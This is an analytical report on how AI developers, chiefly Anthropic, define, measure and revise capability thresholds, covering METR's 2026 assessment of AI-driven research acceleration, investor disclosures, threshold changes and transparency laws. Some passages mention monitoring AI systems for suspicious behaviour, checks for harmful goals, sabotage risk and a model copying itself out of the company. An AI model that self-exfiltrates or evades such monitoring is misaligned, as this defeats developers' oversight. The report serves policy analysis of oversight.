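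OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). Even if an agent's day were as productive as a person's, that would make 4.1 days of work for each human day, only just within Cotra's range for a doubling. Agents working in parallel also add less than researchers who think faster. However, OpenAI's High level requires the equivalent of only one good assistant per researcher, so whether OpenAI has reached it depends on how an agent's day of work compares with a mid-career engineer's.

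## What happened when Anthropic approached its factor of two

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Between those dates METR spent eleven weeks at the company examining the evidence, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most others that developers have made under their frameworks.

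### The August Risk Report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covered the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Anthropic listed the reworded threshold for AI research among the changes to its policy since February.

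Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The company therefore also looked at how much AI was speeding up its own work, the kind of earlier signal that METR had asked for in its review of the February report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not doubled its speed.

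Anthropic also had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Its progress had already sped up in 2025, and it was fairly confident that AI had not caused this. But according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" since then. Both could be true if, for example, a better training method raised the pace once and AI then did the extra work needed to sustain it as the easy ideas ran out.

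When Claude Mythos Preview proved an unusually large step forward, Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible and concluded that people, not AI, had made the advances it could identify. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence of the cause but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive.

Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative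 than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because "less than two" could as easily mean 1.3.

### What METR was able to see

METR published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the state of the company's research in October, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report.

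The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

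Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, but it received their scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees gained access to them. Those dates matter because a model may help with research for months before its public release, if it is released at all.

METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it warned that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence was inconclusive, and METR describes much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations.

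### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic had published lower figures earlier in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites two of Anthropic's system cards, one with a speed-up of at least 1.5 and another with about 1.7. He says the figure rose to 1.9 because of the recent unreleased models in METR's data.

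| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 | |
| One indicator in the private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | |
| METR, index of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, same index under other assumptions | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | |
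| METR, overall judgement on all the evidence | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

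METR gave two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The index might have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This judgement rests partly on the redacted evidence. It applies mainly to work with a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR could not tell how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

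METR's staff do not seem to have expected this result. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised himself, notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

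In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate that AI would by now have to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to sustain a doubled pace. The match only weakly supports her estimate, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

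METR's review also addressed whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

### What Anthropic told investors

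Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the risks to investors. It first did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Zinner compares that text with two later versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible, and that it was considering changes to its policies to preserve human control.

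On 10 November, five days after METR's documents appeared, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, and wrote that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications.

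The system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before. In it, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and thought the model was not close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff. The two documents are consistent, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

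Two days later, Zinner looked for a separate announcement on Anthropic's news and policy pages and found none. The filing does not name the future models, give a date or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not pass them on because of Anthropic's redactions.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's models since 2023 in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The November model may be one of the models Anthropic had in mind when it made its determination, but this is a guess.

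### What the determination requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. For this stage, the policy contains a set of plans that Zinner summarises:

- Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems.
- It plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have harmful goals, partly by studying their internal workings.
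- It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws.
- It will describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to external review.

The policy imposes two stricter duties on Anthropic only once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold. Anthropic must then get an external review of Risk Reports with significant redactions, and it must delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

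It is unclear whether either duty has taken effect. Anthropic's determination was about its expected progress, and the company does not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model. The November internal model might change that, but Anthropic would have to make that determination.

The determination also does not commit Anthropic to the stricter steps that it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally. He reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which is the development the threshold is meant to warn of. He reports that Anthropic has told investors it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

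Anthropic does plan to bring in more outside evaluators without waiting for others. It announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It also published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. The access and the figures would give outsiders more regular evidence than a single eleven-week visit, provided the evaluators could publish more of it than METR could.

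### Applying a yes-or-no rule to 1.97

At a speed-up of 1.97, Anthropic makes 1.97 years' worth of normal progress in a year, which is about eleven days' worth short of the threshold. No method available to Anthropic or METR can measure a difference that small, so nobody can tell from a figure of 1.97 whether the company was above or below the threshold.

Whether a company counts a threshold as crossed depends on how sure it has to be. The next table applies four possible standards of certainty to METR's estimate of 1.9, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation that treats 1.9 as the middle of the distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

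| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
| The best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| There is at least a one in four chance that the figure is above 2 | Crossed |
| The company cannot rule out a figure above 2 | Crossed |

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" does not make clear which standard applies. In 2025 the company applied the strictest one to biological weapons, turning on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 at an uplift of 2.53, below the mark of 2.8. A speed-up of 1.97 is proportionally much closer to 2, but Anthropic publicly described it as below the threshold.

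The difference probably arises because the 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was below a threshold. A threshold meant to give early warning needs a similar rule, because waiting for proof that a model has crossed it would delay the warning. A false alarm also does little harm here, since meeting the threshold mainly leads to more monitoring and reporting.

### How the baseline changes the answer

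METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's models had improved relatively slowly for part of that time, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it is. This effect can be large enough to determine the result, as these invented index scores show.

| Earlier period used as the baseline | Points gained per year then | Points gained per year now | Speed-up |
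|---|---|---|---|
| A slow stretch | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| The average of the whole period | 15 | 30 | 2.0 |
| The fastest three generations of models | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

The July policy uses the last of these comparisons, provided AI was not yet contributing much at the time. METR's ratio of 1.9 uses the whole period, so it may overstate how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

The policy also compares progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of that ratio. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, it would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The ratio is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold of two. If AI's share stayed at 80%, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace before AI had doubled the rate.

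This may explain part of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. Cotra, who thinks it had, summarises the rule as twice the fastest earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. A speed-up of 2 with AI contributing most of it would meet the rule as she summarises it, but not under the stricter calculation. The policy's wording supports both readings, because it sets the threshold at double the pace expected without AI but requires only that AI plausibly account for a "substantial part" of the doubling.

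The result also depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. If research had become harder and Anthropic would have slowed to 0.9 times its old pace without AI, the ratio would be 2.2. This part of the rule would therefore require judgement even with perfect benchmark data.

### Why the evidence arrives late

A company can detect a change in pace only after it has trained and tested several models. Suppose it measures its progress as an average over the past twelve months and the true pace suddenly doubles. The average speed-up is only 1.5 after six months and reaches 2 after a full year. If the pace triples instead, the average reaches 2 after six months, when the true pace is already well past the threshold.

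Relying on public data lengthens the delay in recognizing an acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could still have made a case that nothing had changed except for a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely, but outsiders learned about them only because Anthropic gave METR access.

The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An index built from benchmarks that models have nearly mastered may understate an acceleration.

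Measures that give earlier warning tend to track the pace of progress less closely. Employees can say today whether AI helps them, but METR heard that staff now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Trying more ideas doesn't speed up progress proportionally if most fail or have to wait for computing power.

Pretraining loss falls somewhere in between. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan writes that developers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies set limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn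 to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on loss would miss an acceleration that came mainly from that stage.

Training compute would have been an even worse warning sign. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than California's threshold of 10^26 operations to train.

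### Early warning or a free choice of date

There is a good case that the threshold worked. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold while its models were still far from replacing its researchers, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Most of the relevant researchers thought the company had not crossed the threshold in July, which gave it an easy excuse to wait for proof of a doubling, but it did not wait. The number also gave METR something definite to check. If the policy had referred only to "dramatic" acceleration, METR could not have pointed out that Anthropic's own figures came within 2% of the threshold.

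But the warning was not especially early, because METR estimated that Anthropic had already been progressing about twice as fast for a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A company that takes a year to recognise a doubling could be moving much faster by the time it responds.

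The wording also gave Anthropic wide freedom over when to declare the threshold met. Because expectations count, it could have done so in August, when it privately considered a factor above two plausible, or waited past November for more data. Anthropic has not publicly explained what changed between 2 November, when it thought it might meet the threshold soon, and 10 November.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic chose the date for its own benefit, and its incentives were mixed. Investors might welcome evidence that its research was speeding up, but might also worry that safety rules would slow it down. Filing a prospectus may itself have forced Anthropic to address the issue, since a company can be sued for leaving important information out of one. METR's documents may have added pressure by making the figure of 1.97 public.

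The weakness identified in the second reading is more serious because it would remain even if Anthropic had acted in good faith. With the same evidence, a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have chosen the fastest earlier period as its baseline, required a best estimate above two and truthfully reported that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic could prevent this by specifying the index, the baseline period and the required level of confidence before it next applies the rule. Each of these choices would matter more than whether the factor is 1.8, two or 2.5.

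## How changes to the thresholds are recorded and explained

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, using a definition it had adopted four months earlier. It had changed the previous definition in February and again in April. Outsiders can follow these changes because Anthropic publishes its old policies and a changelog, which lists what changed in each version and usually why. xAI removed both of its numeric limits in June 2026 and did not explain the removal in its new framework.

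### Who can change a threshold

Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy gives the Trust no veto. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but gave it no new power over the thresholds. Anthropic can now publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, whereas the March 2025 policy required it to publish beforehand.

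At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Neither company needs a regulator or an outside evaluator to agree.

Some important changes do not go through these procedures. Anthropic's first policy specified the tests, so changing them required board approval. The company dropped this arrangement in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Since then, staff have been able to choose new tests and pass marks without revising the policy. For example, the uplift ratios of 5 and 2.8 for biological weapons come from system cards and Risk Reports, so the policy's changelog did not have to cover the change when Anthropic began to call 2.8 the threshold itself.

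The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. The company thought the new tests were better, and it may have been right. But changing a test or an interpretation can move a threshold in practice without changing its wording.

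### How complete the records are

A redline is better evidence of what changed than a changelog, which contains only what the company thought worth listing. Anthropic has published redlines for version 2.2, which amended a footnote, and for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which made the biggest changes to the list of thresholds. A redline of version 3.0 would have been little use because Anthropic rewrote the whole document. But version 2.1 was a modest revision, and readers had to compare two documents themselves to see how it changed the threshold for AI research.

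The changelogs omit some changes. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, points out that the first policy dealt with "containment", which included the risk of a model copying itself out of the company, while the new one dealt only with security. Anthropic did not list this among the notable changes. OpenAI likewise did not list its change to the twofold testing interval in 2025.

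Anthropic also described its April 2026 change to the AI research threshold in two different ways. It wrote in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes", but wrote on its website that the update did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". On the website, but not in the changelog, Anthropic explained that readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and that it wanted to make clear that it meant progress in AI capabilities. By Cotra's estimate, the two readings give very different thresholds.

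Google DeepMind announces new versions of its framework in short articles. Readers of the September 2025 article can't tell whether a given model would reach a capability level earlier or later than under the previous version.

### Fifteen changes

In the table below, a change is "looser" if the developer would now test or add protections later, less often or in fewer cases, and "stricter" if the opposite is true. The last column shows how close the developer's models were to the old threshold, where known.

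| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Closeness to the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint | Looser | These abilities did not call for ASL-3 | Not known |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Stricter | AI could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | No old threshold |
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of three and drops the sixfold buffer | Looser | Frequent tests were rushed, and nobody could predict the buffer | Last tests three days late |
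| March 2025 | Anthropic splits its AI research threshold | Looser | To clarify which thresholds need more than ASL-3 | Not known |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | Same as above | No old threshold |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops its twofold testing interval | Looser | None | Does not apply |
| April 2025 | OpenAI changes its harm level from "many" people to thousands | Unclear | To set a high bar | Does not apply |
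| August 2025 | xAI replaces draft marks on capability tests with limits on behaviour | Unclear | None known | Grok 4 well above the marks for cyberattacks |
| December 2025 | xAI lowers its harm level from 100 people to 50 | Stricter | Follows California law | Does not apply |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the lower of its two AI research thresholds | Looser | Part of a general rewrite | Increasingly hard to rule out |
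| April 2026 | Anthropic redefines the remaining AI research threshold | Unclear | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Not known |
| By April 2026 | Google DeepMind drops its sixfold testing interval | Looser | None known | Does not apply |
| May 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for novel weapons to replacing scarce experts, but lowers the scale of harm | Unclear | To match the threat of concern | Not known |
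| June 2026 | xAI removes its limits on restricted answers and lying | Looser | None in the framework | Had released a model above the limit on lying |
| July 2026 | Anthropic requires AI progress to be double the fastest earlier pace as well | Looser | A steady pace should not count | Just below, by its private estimate |

Eight of the fifteen changes loosened a rule and three tightened one. Two of those three added new thresholds and the third lowered a harm level, so no developer in the table clearly tightened an existing capability threshold. The table does not cover protections, which a company may improve while loosening a threshold.

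In four cases, the developer changed a threshold when a model was near or past it, or had been earlier. Three of those changes loosened the rule, and it is unclear whether the fourth did. We would expect this pattern if companies move thresholds to avoid crossing them, but also if they find a threshold's flaws only when they have to apply it. Nobody argues much about what "double the rate of progress" means, for example, while progress is nowhere near double. Timing alone therefore can't show which explanation is right, so the reasons for the changes matter more.

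Even a detailed reason for a change can be hard to judge. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger from biological weapons came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

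### How Anthropic split its AI research threshold in March 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Either way, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to need more, "especially" for dramatic acceleration.

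Five months later, Anthropic made these two abilities separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The next table shows them beside the same policy's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
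| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, with a written case expected |

Each threshold's number matches the required level of protection (ASL) for weapons but not for AI research, where threshold 4 requires ASL-3 and threshold 5 requires ASL-4. Critics outside Anthropic wondered whether the "4" was a mistake. One suggested that the company had moved the old threshold up a level because its models were still some way from reaching it.

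The change in security mattered more than the confusing labels. ASL-3 security is meant to stop non-state thieves, while ASL-4 security is meant to stop states. In the 2024 wording, Anthropic expected to need protection against states even for a model that could only replace junior researchers. The 2025 wording required that protection only for dramatic acceleration, and dropped a promise to specify more precisely what the written case would have to contain.

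Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it had "disaggregated" the threshold and provided more detail on the safeguards. On its website, it described the whole revision as "minor updates". In neither place did it mention that it had dropped the expectation of stronger security at the lower level. A redline would have shown this change immediately.

Anthropic had a good case for splitting the threshold. Replacing one junior researcher and doubling the pace of a whole field are very different achievements, so a policy that treats them alike will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Anthropic could have made this argument openly and said which requirements it was relaxing.

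The same changelog entry explains why Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3, and to do the same at each later level. Anthropic said that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that the approach would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

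This explanation leaves out the main benefit of the promise, which was to make Anthropic choose the next test before it had a model that might fail. Anthropic could have kept that benefit without grouping the thresholds if it had promised to define the next test for each danger separately. Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months later, when the old promise would have started to matter.

Some critics concluded that Anthropic had abandoned its ASL-4 thresholds. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, because the company had defined CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, tested Claude Opus 4 against both and ruled out that it had reached either. The employee agreed that the terminology was confusing. A critic then pointed out that AI R&D-4 would require only the written case and no new security or deployment protections, since ASL-3 was already in place. The policy's text supports the critic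 on this point, but the employee was right that Anthropic had kept a higher level and tested for it.

### Two weeks before version 3.0

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold lasted eleven months. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, which no longer contained the threshold.

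The old policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so the company might soon have had to apply the AI R&D-4 requirements without proof that a model could replace a researcher. The new threshold was much higher, roughly the level of AI R&D-5.

Removing the threshold saved Anthropic little work, because it already had ASL-3 security and had already promised to report on sabotage risk. It made that promise when it released Claude Opus 4.5, covering every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the February announcement. The main loss was that, as GovAI notes, Anthropic no longer commits to showing that it has reduced these risks to "acceptable levels", although it recommends a similar "strong argument" to the whole industry.

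GovAI also found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of cyber operations or of radiological and nuclear weapons, though Anthropic has explained the removal of those weapons elsewhere. Cyber operations never had a formal threshold, but Anthropic had kept them on a list of abilities to investigate.

### Learning or retreat

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it as a correction of design mistakes. He always regarded the first policy as a draft to improve on. He had also pushed for the change for about a year, which is some evidence that the difficulty with Opus 4.6 did not prompt it. He wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, and not to assume that a company acts dishonourably whenever it loosens a commitment.

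His main argument is about the incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. He saw no way for Anthropic to build defences against state-backed thieves in time without slowing down or pausing, so he felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, however. He expects ambitious but achievable goals to produce more safety work than goals nobody believes the company can meet.

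Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 partly supports him, since the company would have found it much harder to make if the declaration had required a pause. But declaring the threshold is easier because the company gave up some of the consequences that would have followed.

GovAI's writers first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

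The exception had grown over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

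OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company reduce its own requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Such clauses relax what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't change the threshold itself. This is more honest than redefining the threshold, because outsiders can still see that a model has crossed it.

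Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that companies will apply their thresholds literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release.

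Mowshowitz would let companies loosen their rules, because a company that could never relax a rule would never write a strict one. But he wants changes to be much harder to justify, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, and he thinks companies should sometimes follow a rule they now consider foolish even at significant harm to themselves. This is the better standard, because a company will nearly always find a reason why the threshold should not apply to its latest model, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether that reason is good or just convenient.

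Anthropic already applies a stricter standard to another document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security and other safety work. The company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. It also keeps an archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, with their original wording and target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records, for example, that in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks, which it completed on 6 October and removed from the Roadmap on 19 October.

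The policy contains no equivalent rule for thresholds. Anthropic could promise not to loosen one merely because a model is about to cross it. It could also assess its next model under both the old and new wording, so readers could see whether the change affected the result. This would have been especially useful in July 2026, when Anthropic made its AI research threshold harder to meet while privately estimating that it was just short of a doubling.

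### What the law requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year. A company must also follow the framework it publishes, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025).

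The law is less strict than Anthropic's own policy in that it lets a company apply a new threshold for up to a month before publishing it. Anthropic published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy 27 days apart. If it had relied on the legal deadline, it could have replaced a version before having to publish it.

Removing a threshold surely counts as a material change, but it is less clear whether small edits to the wording do, such as Anthropic's switch in July from "could" to "seems likely". Such edits could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A company that describes its thresholds vaguely may not need to change the text at all, since it can interpret the same words differently.

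A bigger gap is that the duty may not apply to the documents with the most important thresholds. Anthropic endorsed the law and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with it. The company said that under the law, commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate.

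It seems to follow that either company could change a threshold in its voluntary policy without being legally required to justify the change, unless the legal framework incorporates that threshold. A regulator might disagree. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0, but it had been explaining revisions since 2024, before the law existed.

The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to attach a changelog to each update of their framework, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. They must also send the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, though the public may see only a summary. The code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

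It is too early to tell how well these duties work. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and her co-authors still treat the right level of detail for California's frameworks as an open question. New York and Illinois have since followed California's approach, so the answer will affect more than one state. They also think California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Anthropic has revised its thresholds for that danger more often than its other thresholds.

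Securities law has so far produced a record of changes faster than the AI laws have, because anyone could compare successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus within days. But the prospectus did not have to include the supporting evidence.
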